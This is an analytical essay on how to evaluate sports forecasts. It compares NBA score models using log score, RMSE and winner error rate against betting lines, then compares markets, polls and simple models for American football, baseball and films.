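where ℓ is called the length scale. If ℓ were 20 weeks, a feature's values four weeks apart would have a correlation of 0.98, and values 60 weeks apart would have almost none. A very long length scale brings back the plain model, since the feature then hardly changes. Venue works the same way, except that it has only two values.

Because each team has its own functions, each can have its own home advantage. There is evidence that this advantage varies by team. *The Advantage of Playing Home in NBA* (Ribeiro, Mukherjee and Zeng, 2016) uses play-by-play records to compare scoring rates at home and away from 2004–05 to 2013–14. Its rates imply that Cleveland scored roughly seven points a game more at home than away, while New Jersey scored less than two points more.

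A team may change less over the 28-week summer break than over 28 weeks with games, so Adams and colleagues let the model estimate how many weeks the break should count as. Most of the estimates were below 28. Manner (2015), in *Modeling and forecasting the outcomes of NBA basketball games*, found persistent changes in team strength when he combined several seasons, but not within single seasons. Both results are compatible with teams changing too slowly to detect in six months of noisy scores. Neither model is well suited to sudden changes. Adams and colleagues point out that a smooth curve is a poor fit for a team whose star has just had a season-ending injury.

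With four choices of information (none, date, venue, or both) and one to five features, there are twenty versions.

### Forecasting four weeks at a time

The test covered roughly ten thousand games. Adams and colleagues divided each season into four-week blocks and forecast each block using only earlier games. Forecasts for February 2005, for example, could use results up to the end of January. After each block, they retrained every version before forecasting the next. They excluded data from before the previous two seasons because old results might have worsened the plain model's forecasts, since that model cannot discount them.

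The exact forecast has no formula, so the researchers used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method that draws many plausible sets of features in proportion to how well each fits the data. They ran ten simulations for each block and kept 100 draws from each simulation. Each draw gives two expected scores, a standard deviation and a correlation, which together define one bell curve. The predictive distribution is the average of the 1,000 bell curves.

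An alternative would have been to simulate thousands of final scores and smooth them into a curve. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), which documents a software package for scoring forecasts, warns that the log score then depends heavily on how much smoothing the analyst chose if the result falls in the tail, where there are few simulated scores. Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, also favour averaging the curves where the model permits it. So the small differences in log score between versions are unlikely to be artefacts of smoothing, although some randomness from the simulation remains.

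Averaging the curves also makes the forecast reflect uncertainty about the teams. If each curve has a standard deviation of 11 points and their centres have a standard deviation of 3 points, the averaged curve has a standard deviation of √(11² + 3²), or about 11.4 points.

To save computing time, Adams and colleagues estimated the length scales and related settings once, on games from 2002 to 2004, and then kept them fixed. The forecasts for those seasons therefore drew slightly on games that had not yet been played. They expected the effect to be very small, and their results support this. With three features, adding date and venue improved the log score by an average of 0.065 nats from 2002 to 2004 and by 0.067 in the later seasons, when the forecasts used no future games.

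### Where the measures agree

These are the results over all eight seasons.

| Information used | Measure | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain) | Log score | −7.647 | −7.650 | −7.646 | −7.647 | −7.650 |
| | Winner error rate | 38.8% | 38.6% | 38.5% | 38.2% | 38.6% |
| | RMSE | 16.63 | 16.61 | 16.59 | 16.59 | 16.61 |
| Date | Log score | −7.620 | −7.621 | −7.615 | −7.613 | −7.618 |
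| | Winner error rate | 36.8% | 37.3% | 36.5% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| | RMSE | 16.46 | 16.39 | 16.34 | 16.33 | 16.35 |
| Venue | Log score | −7.621 | −7.618 | −7.612 | −7.618 | −7.616 |
| | Winner error rate | 36.1% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 35.6% |
| | RMSE | 16.41 | 16.37 | 16.25 | 16.33 | 16.32 |
| Date and venue | Log score | −7.607 | −7.594 | −7.580 | −7.581 | −7.586 |
| | Winner error rate | 35.8% | 35.8% | 34.1% | 34.1% | 34.0% |
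| | RMSE | 16.38 | 16.19 | 16.10 | 16.07 | 16.14 |

The five plain versions take the last five places on every measure, and the versions with date, venue and at least three features take the first three. From the plain model to the best of the others, the log score rises from about −7.647 to −7.580, the winner error rate falls from about 38.5% to 34%, and RMSE falls from about 16.6 to 16.1. (The betting lines, at 30.9% and 14.95, beat all twenty versions.)

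A gambler using Kelly's rule and the better model would increase his wealth by about 7% a game against margin-free odds set with the plain model. This gain corresponds to an improvement of 0.067 nats, which is small relative to a score of −7.6.

The RMSE combines the errors in both teams' scores, as it did in the invented game. Dividing by √2 gives the typical error for one team, so 16.6 and 16.1 correspond to 11.7 and 11.4 points per team. Comparing the 16.1 directly with another study's error per team would make this model look far worse than it is.

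Much of the agreement between the log score and RMSE comes from the design. If each version's stated spread matches its own errors and the correlation stays the same, the log score of a Gaussian forecast should rise by twice the logarithm of the ratio of the RMSEs. With three features, the predicted gain from date and venue is 2 ln(16.59/16.10) = 0.060 nats, and the actual gain was 0.066.

The winner error rate shows a different pattern. Entine and Small (2007), in *The Role of Rest in the NBA Home-Court Advantage*, counted 2,415 games from 2004–05 and 2005–06, of which home teams won 60.5%, so always picking the home team would have been wrong 39.5% of the time. The plain model, averaged over its five versions, had the same error rate in those two seasons. It estimated the strength of every offence and defence in the league, yet picked winners no better than a rule that needs only the schedule.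 Unlike that rule, the model also estimates how many points to expect and which home teams are likely to win, but the winner error rate gives it no credit for either.

### How much of a gap is chance

The published table has no standard errors, so readers have to estimate them. The overall column weights each season equally, even though 2009 was still in progress when Adams and colleagues wrote. Every model's 2009 error rate corresponds to a whole number of misses in 210 games, while a full season has about 1,200. Each 2009 game therefore counts nearly six times as much as a game from another season, and the overall averages are about as noisy as plain averages over 6,000 games.

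We can use the paired method to get rough standard errors. If two versions' predictions for each team's score typically differ by one point, the difference between their log scores has a standard deviation of about 0.13 nats per game, which gives a standard error of 0.0017 over 6,000 games. If the predictions differ by three points, the standard error is about 0.005. Even with the larger standard error, the 0.067 nats gained from date and venue is more than ten standard errors. If dependence between games doubled the standard error, the gain would still be more than five standard errors, too large to attribute plausibly to chance.

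The standard error of the difference in winner error rate between two versions depends on how often they pick different teams. It is about 0.4 percentage points if they disagree in 10% of games and about 0.65 if they disagree in 25%.

### Three, four or five features

Among the versions with date and venue, the best number of features depends on the measure. The version with three features has the best log score (−7.580), the one with four has the best RMSE (16.07), and the one with five has the lowest winner error rate (34.0%).

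Such a split could arise because extra features can describe match-ups better, but learning each one from the same limited number of games adds noise to the predictions. That noise affects the measures differently, so a fifth feature could improve a few close picks while making the predicted scores slightly worse.

The gaps between the leading versions are small. With three features, the log score is better than with four by 0.001 nats, less than the rough standard error. With five, the winner error rate is 0.1 percentage points lower than with four, or about one game in a season. Without 2009, four features would give the best log score as well as the best RMSE. Five would still give the lowest error rate, by about 0.4 percentage points, or around one standard error. Adams and colleagues say the effect of the number of features is unclear, and they don't name a best version.

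*Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar near-tie between two kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a transformer. The transformer picked slightly more winners (72.95% against 72.80%), a difference that could easily be luck, but the LSTM had the better Brier score (0.1589 against 0.1609). The transformer also had the higher AUC (0.843 against 0.827). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen win received a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss, so it depends only on the order of the probabilities. A model that orders games better but has a worse Brier score probably has a calibration problem, which rescaling its probabilities might fix.

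### Venue or date

Averaged over the five feature counts, the models with only the date and the models with only the venue have the same log score, −7.617. Their RMSEs are close, at 16.37 and 16.34. But the date models picked the wrong winner in 36.9% of games and the venue models in 36.0%.

Home advantage is the obvious place to look for a mechanism, because it acts directly on the margin. Entine and Small put it at 3.24 points a game. For a model that ignores it, every forecast margin is off by that amount on average. With a standard deviation of 11.7 points per team and a correlation of 0.4, the formula for errors in the margin gives a cost of

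3.24² / (4 × 11.7² × 0.6) = 0.032 nats

a game, and the venue models' actual gain over the plain model was 0.031.

Knowing the venue also changes many picks. Suppose the margins predicted without venue have a standard deviation of 5 points. The visitors would then be favourites by less than 3.24 points in about a quarter of games, and allowing for home advantage would switch those picks to the home team. The home team would win about 55% of these games, so each switch would raise the chance of being right from 45% to 55%, and the overall error rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points. The venue models actually reduced it by 2.6 points.

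Including the date can improve a model's log score without changing its picks, because the model can then follow changes in scoring across the league. NBA teams averaged 93.4 points a game in 2003–04, according to Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Competition Committee Reviewing Offense Defense Balance* (2024), and the league then cracked down on defensive hand-checking. The average rose to 97.2 the next season, according to Basketball-Reference. A model still predicting the old scoring level would have been 3.8 points too low for each team. That error would lower its log score by about 0.075 nats a game without changing its picks. In 2004–05, including the date improved the log score by 0.067 nats on average, one of its two largest gains.

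This can't be the whole explanation, because in the same season the date models also cut the winner error rate from 41.9% to 38.0%. They must therefore have picked up changes in the teams as well as in the league. If the date had helped only with totals, it should also have lowered RMSE to about 16.2, well below that of the venue models, because RMSE weights errors in the total and the margin equally. In fact, the venue models had a slightly lower RMSE than the date models.

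The gap in winner error is also uncertain. If the two kinds of model disagree on a quarter of their picks, the gap is about one and a half standard errors. Much of it comes from the 210 games of 2009, where the venue models were wrong 30.5% of the time and the date models 35.6%, a difference of about eleven games. Without that season, the gap falls from 1.0 to 0.4 percentage points. The best reason to think some of the gap is real is that home advantage should have this effect. In the 2006 season, for example, the two kinds of model had almost identical log scores and RMSEs, but the venue models' error rate was 1.2 percentage points lower.

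### Errors in the total and errors in the margin

In 2009 the one-feature model with the date had a lower winner error rate than the one-feature plain model (35.7% against 36.7%), but it was clearly worse on the log score (−7.703 against −7.653) and on RMSE (17.46 against 16.86).

The lead in winner error is two games, with 75 misses against 77. If the models picked different teams in only 30 of the 210 games, a difference of five or six could easily arise by chance, so a lead of two is almost no evidence that one model predicts winners better.

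Together, the losses on the other two measures suggest that the extra error was mainly in the predicted total. The average squared error was higher by 17.46² − 16.86² = 20.6 square points. With the same spread and correlation as before, each square point of error lowers the log score by about 0.0026 nats if it comes from the total and 0.0060 if it comes from the margin. The full increase would therefore lower the log score by about 0.05 nats if it came from the total, or about 0.12 if it came from the margin. The actual loss was 0.050.

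So the date model probably got the overall level of scoring wrong. If the plain model had the level right, an error of a little over three points per team, in the same direction for both teams, would produce the whole gap. Such an error doesn't change the predicted margin, so the date model could predict scores less accurately without picking fewer winners. The two-feature versions show almost the same pattern. The date model has two fewer misses than the plain one, a log score 0.051 nats lower and an RMSE 0.61 higher.

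With three or more features, the date models had better log scores and lower RMSEs than the plain ones in 2009. This may be because a single feature has to follow both the league's scoring level and the changes in each team, which may happen at different speeds. The calendar may have made this worse. The league plays about 210 games in four weeks, so the 2009 figures may rest on a single block at the start of the season. In that case the model had to carry its scoring level across the summer, with no new games to correct it. Adams and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the 2009 results were erratic because there were fewer blocks to average over.

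An error in the scoring level can also make a version's rank differ widely between measures over the full eight seasons, because the log score gives such errors less weight than RMSE does. The one-feature version with date and venue ranks fifth of twenty on the log score but twelfth on RMSE. The three-feature version with venue alone is just behind it on the log score (−7.612 against −7.607) and well ahead on RMSE (16.25 against 16.38). Most of the difference comes from 2002 and 2009, when the one-feature version did much worse on both measures. In 2002 its average squared error was higher by 28 square points and its log score was lower by 0.076 nats, close to the 0.072 drop that errors in the total would produce.

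The conversion from square points to nats is crude, since each version estimates its own spread and correlation. It can distinguish 0.05 from 0.12 nats, but not values that differ by a hundredth of a nat. It would also attribute most of the venue models' gain over the plain model to the totals, which makes little sense because home advantage should mainly affect the margin. With the individual forecasts, an analyst could settle the question by computing the errors in the total and the margin separately for every game.

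## The same NBA games against the betting line

Adams and colleagues also compared their models with the betting line, which they treated as the forecast of human experts. In every season from 2002 to 2009, the line had a lower winner error rate and RMSE than any of the twenty versions. It has no published log score, because bookmakers don't say how uncertain they are.

### From two bets to a predicted score

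Before each game, bookmakers publish a point spread and an over/under. The spread is a handicap that gives a bet on either team a roughly even chance of winning. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the Los Angeles Lakers are at −4.5 against the Cleveland Cavaliers. A bet on the Lakers wins if they win by five points or more, and a bet on Cleveland wins otherwise. The half point rules out a tied bet. The over/under is a threshold for the combined score. If it is 210.5, a final score of 108–105 pays those who bet on the over, and 103–99 pays those who bet on the under.

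Together the two numbers imply a score. The minus sign marks the favourite, so if the Lakers are at home, the line puts them 4.5 points ahead. With h for the home score and a for the away score,

h + a = 210.5

h − a = 4.5

Adding the equations gives 2h = 215, so the predicted score is 107.5 to 103.

Mateos (2019), in *Does the winning team always covers the point spread?*, lists real betting lines beside final scores. On 15 May 2017, Boston were at home to Washington with a spread of −5 and a total of 210, which implies a score of 107.5–102.5. Boston won 115–105, so the line favored the winner and missed the score by √(7.5² + 2.5²) = 7.9 points. Two days later, Boston were four-point underdogs at home to Cleveland with a total of 219, which implies 107.5–111.5. Boston lost 104–117, and the line missed by 6.5 points.

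Stekler, Sendor and Verlander (2009), in *Issues in Sports Forecasting*, point out that the spread is the median of the probability distribution of the score difference. Forecasting the mean minimizes RMSE, but in basketball the mean and median are nearly equal.

### Eight seasons of lines

Over all eight seasons, the line picked the wrong winner in 30.9% of games and had an RMSE of 14.95. The lowest figures among the twenty versions were 34.0% and 16.07. For each season, the table compares the line with the lowest figure from any version. This favours the models because the best version is chosen after the results are known.

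| Season | Line, winner error | Best model, winner error | Line, RMSE | Best model, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 30.9% | 35.1% | 14.91 | 15.90 |
| 2003 | 32.2% | 34.9% | 14.41 | 15.55 |
| 2004 | 29.7% | 34.0% | 14.55 | 15.75 |
| 2005 | 31.4% | 33.2% | 14.70 | 15.19 |
| 2006 | 33.3% | 36.2% | 15.36 | 16.52 |
| 2007 | 30.6% | 33.2% | 15.18 | 16.57 |
| 2008 | 29.8% | 31.5% | 14.95 | 15.86 |
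| 2009 | 29.4% | 29.5% | 15.49 | 16.67 |

The line's own error rate ranged from 29.4% to 33.3%, but this is almost no evidence that bookmakers had good and bad years. In the seven full seasons, the rates have a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, which is what luck alone would produce if the line had a constant 31% chance of being wrong in each of about 1,200 games a season.

In 2009 the one-feature version with venue missed 29.5% of winners, almost the same as the line, but its RMSE was 16.70 against the line's 15.49. The comparison covers only 210 games. If the model and the line picked different teams in a fifth of them, the standard error of the difference in winner error is about three percentage points, so the similar error rates are only weak evidence that the model had caught up. Over the seven full seasons, the same assumption gives a standard error of about 0.5 points,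 and the line's lead of 3.1 points over the best version is about six times that.

### An estimated log score for the line

Calculating a log score requires the probability of the result, but the betting line gives only the centre of the bookmaker's forecast. A bookmaker could set a spread of −4.5 whether they expect to miss the margin by 6 points or by 24. Adams and colleagues therefore report no log score for the experts. We can estimate one by assuming a bell curve around each predicted score.

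Let both teams' scores have the same variance, and take the correlation of 0.4 that was typical of the models. An RMSE of 14.95 implies a variance of 14.95²/2 = 111.75 for each team, or a standard deviation of 10.6 points. When the stated variance and correlation match the errors, the last term of the Gaussian formula averages −1. The line's average log score is then

−ln(2π) − ln(111.75 × √(1 − 0.4²)) − 1 = −1.838 − 4.629 − 1 = −7.467

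or about −7.47 nats. The best score among the twenty versions was −7.580.

We can test the method on the models, whose log scores we know. The version with the lowest RMSE, which has four features and uses both date and venue, has a reported score of −7.581, while the formula gives −7.61. The formula's scores are too low by 0.02 to 0.04 nats for all twenty versions. A correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.4 would remove the difference for the four-feature version, so the models' errors may have been slightly more correlated than we assumed. If the same is true of the line, its estimated score of −7.47 is slightly too low, and −7.44 would be closer.

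The assumed correlation changes both estimates, but the distance between them stays at 0.14 nats if it is the same for both.

| Correlation | Betting line | Four-feature model, same formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −7.53 | −7.68 |
| 0.3 | −7.51 | −7.65 |
| 0.4 | −7.47 | −7.61 |
| 0.5 | −7.41 | −7.55 |
| 0.6 | −7.33 | −7.48 |

These rows assume that the errors have the stated correlation. Manner's basic model provides a rough check. Its errors in the margin had a variance of 136.6 in the 2013–14 season. If the line's errors in the margin had about the same variance, the variance of 111.75 for its errors in each team's score implies a correlation of 0.39. The check is rough because Manner's season is later and he fitted the model to the same games he used to measure its errors.

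A forecaster who didn't trust any of these correlations could state a correlation of zero. Her average log score would then depend only on the RMSE, however correlated the errors actually were. It would be −7.55, which is still better than the score of any of the twenty versions.

Fitting the variance after the games gives the line an advantage, because a bookmaker would have had to choose it beforehand. This advantage seems small. The size of the line's errors changed little from year to year, and a bookmaker who used the previous season's RMSE each season would have scored only about 0.001 nats a game worse on average.

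So the line leads the four-feature model by about 0.11 nats if we use the model's reported score, and by 0.14 if we use the formula for both. Adding date and venue to the plain model had improved its score by 0.066 nats. By this estimate, the best model still trailed the line by about twice that gain.

Log scores under the fitted bell curve also rank the two Boston games differently from squared error. The line missed by less in the Cleveland game than in the Washington game (6.5 points against 7.9), but the Cleveland forecast has the lower log score (−6.78 against −6.72). The Cleveland error was mostly in the margin, which was off by 9 points, while the Washington error was mostly in the total.

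### Where the line was better

The winner error rate makes the model's progress look better. These figures are for four features, and the line's log score is our estimate.

| Measure | Plain model | With date and venue | Betting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner error rate | 38.2% | 34.1% | 30.9% |
| RMSE | 16.59 | 16.07 | 14.95 |
| Log score | −7.647 | −7.581 | about −7.47 |

Using date and venue closed more than half the gap with the betting line in winner error, but less than a third of the gap in RMSE, possibly because date and venue mainly improved predictions of the margin, while the line also predicted the total much better.

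We can check this by asking how large the errors in the margin must be to produce a given winner error rate. Suppose predicted margins follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and the errors follow an independent one with standard deviation e. A pick is wrong when the error has the opposite sign to the predicted margin and is larger. On a chart of the two quantities, each measured in its own standard deviations, every direction is equally likely, and the wrong picks fill two wedges with an angle of arctan(e/τ) each. The winner error rate w is therefore arctan(e/τ)/π. If D is the standard deviation of the actual margins, so that D² = τ² + e², this rearranges to

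e = D sin(πw)

Reducing wrong picks from 38.2% to 34.1% then means cutting the squared error in the margin by about 11%, and reducing them further to 30.9% means cutting it by about another 12%. The overall squared error fell by 6% in the first step and 13% in the second. With a correlation of 0.4, the margin accounts for 30% of the overall squared error and the total score for the other 70%, so the squared error in the total score must have fallen by about 4% in the first step and about 14% in the second.

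The formula ignores home advantage, which shifts margins away from zero, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. But the difference between 4% and 14% is large enough to take seriously. It suggests that the models predicted the total points in a game much less accurately than the bookmakers did, a weakness that the winner error rate doesn't measure.

### Odds on the winner

Moneyline odds, which are odds on the winner alone, would give a log score without any assumption about spread or correlation. Zimmermann's *Wages of wins* gives the example of a game between the Atlanta Hawks and the visiting Detroit Pistons. A bettor had to stake $300 on Atlanta to win $100, while $100 on Detroit would win $240. These odds correspond to probabilities of 300/400 = 75.0% and 100/340 = 29.4%, or 71.8% and 28.2% without the bookmaker's margin. The bookmaker's log score is ln 0.718 = −0.33 if Atlanta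 wins and ln 0.282 = −1.27 if Detroit does. An analyst could average the bookmaker's log scores over a season and compare the result with each model's.

Moneylines also make it easy to score games with no favourite, known as pick 'ems. In the 2016 season, favourites won 71.2% of the games that had one, according to Zimmermann. Counting the 115 pick 'ems as coin flips lowers the expected hit rate to 69.4%. A winner error rate therefore depends on how the analyst treats these games, but the log score penalises each one by 0.69 nats. Pick 'ems may have slightly affected the NBA study. The line's 29.4% error rate for 2009 does not correspond to a whole number of misses in 210 games, so Adams and colleagues may have left out a few games with a spread of zero.

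Without moneylines, a bell curve of final margins centred on the spread gives approximate win probabilities. With a standard deviation of 11.7 points, as in Manner's 2013–14 data, a 4.5-point favourite has a 65% chance of winning. *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* (Paul and Weinbach, 2008) reports an average spread of 5.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.2, in 3,625 games from 2004–05 to 2006–07. If the converted probabilities are right, spreads like these should produce a log score of about −0.60 and a winner error rate of about 31%, which match the line's actual results.

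*Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) uses a benchmark that gives the home team a 59.3% chance of winning every game, which is the share of regular-season games that home teams won from 2008 to 2017. If home teams keep winning at that rate, the benchmark's log score is −0.68 and its error rate is 40.7%.

### What the experts knew

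The models were given past scores, the date and the venue, but Adams and colleagues point out that bettors could also use injury reports and the identities of the referees. Referees might matter especially for the total, since a crew that calls many fouls could raise both teams' scores, but the published results aren't enough to confirm this.

An injury can substantially lower a model's log score if the model has no data on it. Suppose a star's absence reduces his team's score by six points. With the four-feature model's variance and a correlation of 0.4, the extra error lowers its expected log score for that game by 6²/(2 × 129 × 0.84) = 0.17 nats. If one game in five had a surprise of this size, the average loss would be 0.03 nats, roughly a quarter of the betting line's lead.

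The schedule was public, but the models could not use it in detail. Manner estimates that a team does about 1.9 points worse when it plays on consecutive days. Ignoring this effect would lower the log score by about 0.011 nats in an affected game, so it would explain less than a tenth of the betting line's lead even if every game were affected.

The age of the models' information is another likely cause. The models forecast four weeks at a time, so some of their forecasts were nearly a month old at tip-off, while bookmakers and bettors had seen the previous night's results and could also react on the day of the game. Gandar, Dare and colleagues (1998), in *Informed Traders and Price Variations in the Betting Market*, found that NBA spreads were significantly better forecasts at the close of betting than at the opening. Gandar, Zuber and Dare (2000) found the same for totals. Stekler and colleagues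 doubt that much news about the teams arrives in those few hours, and credit informed bettors with correcting errors in the opening line.

The line is therefore a demanding benchmark, and losing to it doesn't show that matrix factorization is a poor way to use old scores. Testing that would require giving the models the missing information or finding experts willing to forecast a month ahead. It was also hard to beat the line with Manner's models, which were tested on later seasons. But combining their forecasts with the line gave slight improvements, so the line probably didn't reflect all the information in the scores.

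### Is a betting line a forecast?

The betting line may not be an expert forecast. If bookmakers choose the spread that attracts equal money to both sides, they collect their commission whoever wins, and the spread reflects what bettors want to back. Fans who overrate a popular team would then move the spread away from the best prediction.

Many economists, including Stekler and colleagues, have said that bookmakers set lines to balance bets. Adams and colleagues agree, but they think this makes the lines accurate, because well-informed people bet against a wrong line until it moves.

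The evidence on betting volumes is hard to reconcile with balanced books. Whelan (2026) collects much of it in *The Book Balancing Myth* and calls the balancing theory completely wrong. He cites *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (Levitt, 2004), which analysed an American football betting contest where at least two-thirds of the bets were on one side in almost half the games. A bookmaker with balanced books would also have steady profits. Whelan quotes a finding from *Illegal Sports Bookmakers*, Strumpf's study of the records of prosecuted bookmakers, that a large one could win or lose $100,000 in a day on bets of half a million. He adds that the weekly profit rates of three large sportsbooks in New York State swing widely, and that one of them, BetMGM, lost money in a week of October 2024.

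Even if bookmakers don't try to balance the bets on each side, they might distort the line on purpose. Levitt argues that bookmakers predict games better than bettors do and exploit bettors' biases. If the public likes favourites, for instance, a bookmaker can make the favourite's handicap slightly too large and profit because the underdog then beats the spread more than half the time.

Paul and Weinbach looked for this in the NBA. On average, 58% of bets were on the favourite and 59% were on the over. The favourite's share was about 14 percentage points higher when it was playing away. These figures count bets, so a few large bets could have offset many small ones, though Paul and Weinbach think betting limits make that unlikely. Yet underdogs beat the spread 50.7% of the time and overs won 50.7% of the time, neither clearly different from half. Betting against the public wasn't profitable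 even when more than 80% of bets were on one side. Paul and Weinbach suggest that NBA bookmakers post what they believe is the best forecast and collect their commission over the season.

Underdogs beat the spread 50.7% of the time. Since the line's errors in predicting the margin are about 11.7 points, this corresponds to spreads that are too large by 0.2 points on average. Allowing for sampling error, the bias could be as large as about 0.7 points. The strongest evidence of distortion comes from games with favourites of more than eight points, where underdogs beat the spread 53.3% of the time, equivalent to a bias of about one point. We estimate that even this bias would lower the line's log score by only 0.004 nats in those games and would almost never change the predicted winner.

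Totals may have a larger bias. *Learning, Price Formation and the Early Season Bias in the NBA* (Baryla, Borghesi and colleagues, 2007) found that over/under lines are significantly biased early in each season, while spreads are not. Line movements during the day didn't fully remove the bias, and a simple betting strategy against the closing totals won 56.7% of the time. If errors in the total have a standard deviation of about 18 points, that win rate implies that the lines it bet against were off by roughly three points. A bias like this raises RMSE and lowers the log score without changing the winner error rate. It would fit the line's results for 2009, when it had its lowest winner error rate and its highest RMSE, because the 2009 games may come only from the opening weeks of a season. But the excess RMSE is about half a point, which is only one standard error over 210 games.

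The bookmakers' motives have little effect on the comparison with the models. Any distortion makes the line a worse forecast, so an undistorted line would have beaten the models by slightly more. The motives do affect who deserves credit for the line's accuracy. If Paul and Weinbach are right, the accuracy comes mostly from bookmakers and the consultants who advise them, but the improvement between opening and closing lines suggests that some of it comes from bettors.

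## American football and baseball: experts, betting markets and simple models

The NBA betting line beat all twenty versions of the model, but the size of its lead depended on the measure. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared markets with polls and very simple models on more than 7,000 National Football League (NFL) games, nearly 20,000 Major League Baseball (MLB) games and 97 films. The markets were usually the most accurate, but by a surprisingly small margin.

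### Six forecasts of an NFL game

Two of the six football forecasts came from markets: the Las Vegas point spread and TradeSports, an exchange where people traded contracts on the winner. Two came from polls. For one, the researchers asked 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk each week in 2008 how likely each team was to win, paid them three cents an answer, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. The other averaged 1.4 million forecasts from Probability Sports, an online contest that offered cash prizes and scored forecasts with a version of the Brier score.

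The last two were models. The baseline gives the home team a 58% chance in every game, the long-run share of NFL games that home teams won. The win-loss model starts at 58% and adds half the difference between the teams' winning percentages over their last 16 games. If the home team has won 12 of 16 and the visitors 6, the home team's chance is 58% + (75% − 37.5%)/2, or about 77%.

Goel and colleagues converted point spreads into win probabilities and evaluated them by RMSE, calibration error and discrimination. Their RMSE for win probabilities is the square root of the Brier score. For calibration error, they rounded the forecasts to the nearest 5% and took the root-mean-square gap between each rounded forecast and the share of games with that forecast that the home team won. Discrimination, the square root of the resolution described earlier, is the root-mean-square gap between those shares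 and the overall share of home wins, so higher is better.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Discrimination | RMSE of win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| TradeSports | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Probability Sports | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Win-loss model | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Mechanical Turk | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

Apart from rounding, one formula connects the columns. If b is the share of games that home teams win,

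RMSE² = b(1 − b) + (calibration error)² − (discrimination)²

With b = 0.58, the mean squared error for Las Vegas is 0.2436 + 0.0004 − 0.0289 = 0.2151, so its RMSE is 0.46. The first term is the same for every forecaster and much larger than the other two, so even a big difference in discrimination changes the RMSE very little.

The Mechanical Turk poll looks badly calibrated, but it covered only 15 weeks, or perhaps 225 games. If those games fell into a dozen bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecast a calibration error of about 0.1 and inflate its discrimination. I would not conclude much about the poll from either measure.

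### What a 3% gap leaves out

In predicting the final margin, the markets had an RMSE of 13.3 points, Probability Sports 13.4, the win-loss model 13.7 and the baseline 14.5. Goel and colleagues stress that the win-loss model was only 3% worse than the markets.

Most of the markets' 13.3-point error is luck that no forecaster could remove, so any percentage difference between forecasts looks small. The win-loss model's error was only 3% larger. Compared with the baseline, which uses only home advantage, the markets cut the average squared error from 210 to 177 square points, a reduction of 33. The model cut it by 23, about two-thirds as much. Discrimination gives nearly the same fraction, since 0.14²/0.17² is 0.68. The model therefore lacked about a third of the predictive information that the markets added to home advantage.

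If each forecaster states a standard deviation that matches its own errors, the market's log score for the margin is better by ln(13.7/13.3) = 0.03 nats a game. A gambler using Kelly's rule could use that advantage to grow his bankroll by about 3% a game. Goel and colleagues accept that small differences can add up for gamblers and high-frequency traders, but they doubt that a gap of this size would change a firm's decision about a new product. That seems right when the firm makes few such decisions and other errors are larger.

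They also looked at lopsided matchups, between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 games and one that had lost at least 9 of its last 16. The baseline's RMSE rose to 15.1 points, compared with 13.2 for Las Vegas and 13.5 for the win-loss model. This test favors the model because the researchers chose the games using the same records that the model uses.

In baseball, the market and the win-loss model both had an RMSE of 0.49 for win probabilities, compared with 0.50 for the baseline. The market's discrimination was 0.09 and the model's was 0.07. Squaring these figures suggests that the model had about 60% of the market's resolution, although rounding makes this fraction uncertain. Unlike the model, the market could take account of information such as the starting pitchers.

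The film results support simple models more strongly. The Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market, predicted the logarithm of opening-weekend revenue with an RMSE of 0.65. A model that used only the number of screens and the volume of web searches had an RMSE of 0.69, and a baseline that predicted the same revenue for every film had 1.90. Relative to that baseline, the model achieved 98% of the market's reduction in squared error. The model also had a lower calibration error (0.27 against 0.34), though with 97 films the difference may be due to chance. Neither forecast was precise in dollars, since an error of 0.65 in log revenue is a factor of 1.9 in revenue.

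### Newspaper experts

*Predicting the outcomes of National Football League games* (Boulier and Stekler, 2003) compared the picks of the sports editor of *The New York Times* with the betting market and with the newspaper's power scores, which rate teams by their results, margins and opponents. Over 1,212 games from 1994 to 2000, the editor picked 59.7% of winners. Picking the team with the higher power score gave 60.8%, and always picking the home team gave 61.1%. The betting market's favourite won 65.8% of the time.

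The market had a timing advantage because the editor published his picks several days before the games, while the betting lines came from the day before or the day itself. This advantage can't explain why he did no better than the power scores, which appeared at almost the same time as his picks. When Boulier and Stekler added his picks to a model that already used power scores and home advantage, they found no clear improvement.

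Boulier and Stekler's results also show that comparing forecasts in different formats can make the worse one look better. The model with power scores and home advantage had a Brier score of 0.234, while the market's picks had 0.351. But the model gave probabilities, and the market's picks counted as forecasts of 100%, for which the Brier score equals the winner error rate. When they turned the model's probabilities into picks too, its score rose to 0.382, worse than the market's. That comparison is fair but ignores the size of each spread. Goel and colleagues converted the spreads into probabilities, which gave the market a Brier score of about 0.21 over a longer period, also better than the model's 0.234.

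One editor may not be representative of experts. Among the four former players and coaches Boulier and Stekler list, Cris Collinsworth picked about 67% of winners from 1996 to 1998 and Jerry Glanville about 59%. Collinsworth roughly matched the market, but he was the best of the four, and his hit rate has a standard error of nearly two percentage points.

The largest comparison is Song, Boulier and Stekler (2007), in *The comparative accuracy of judgmental and model forecasts of American football games*. It covers about 31,000 forecasts for the 2000 and 2001 seasons, nearly 18,000 of them from 70 experts and the rest from statistical systems. Stekler and colleagues give these results:

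| Forecaster | Picked the winner | Picked the right side of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62% | 50% |
| Statistical systems | 62% | 50% |
| Betting market | 66% | – |

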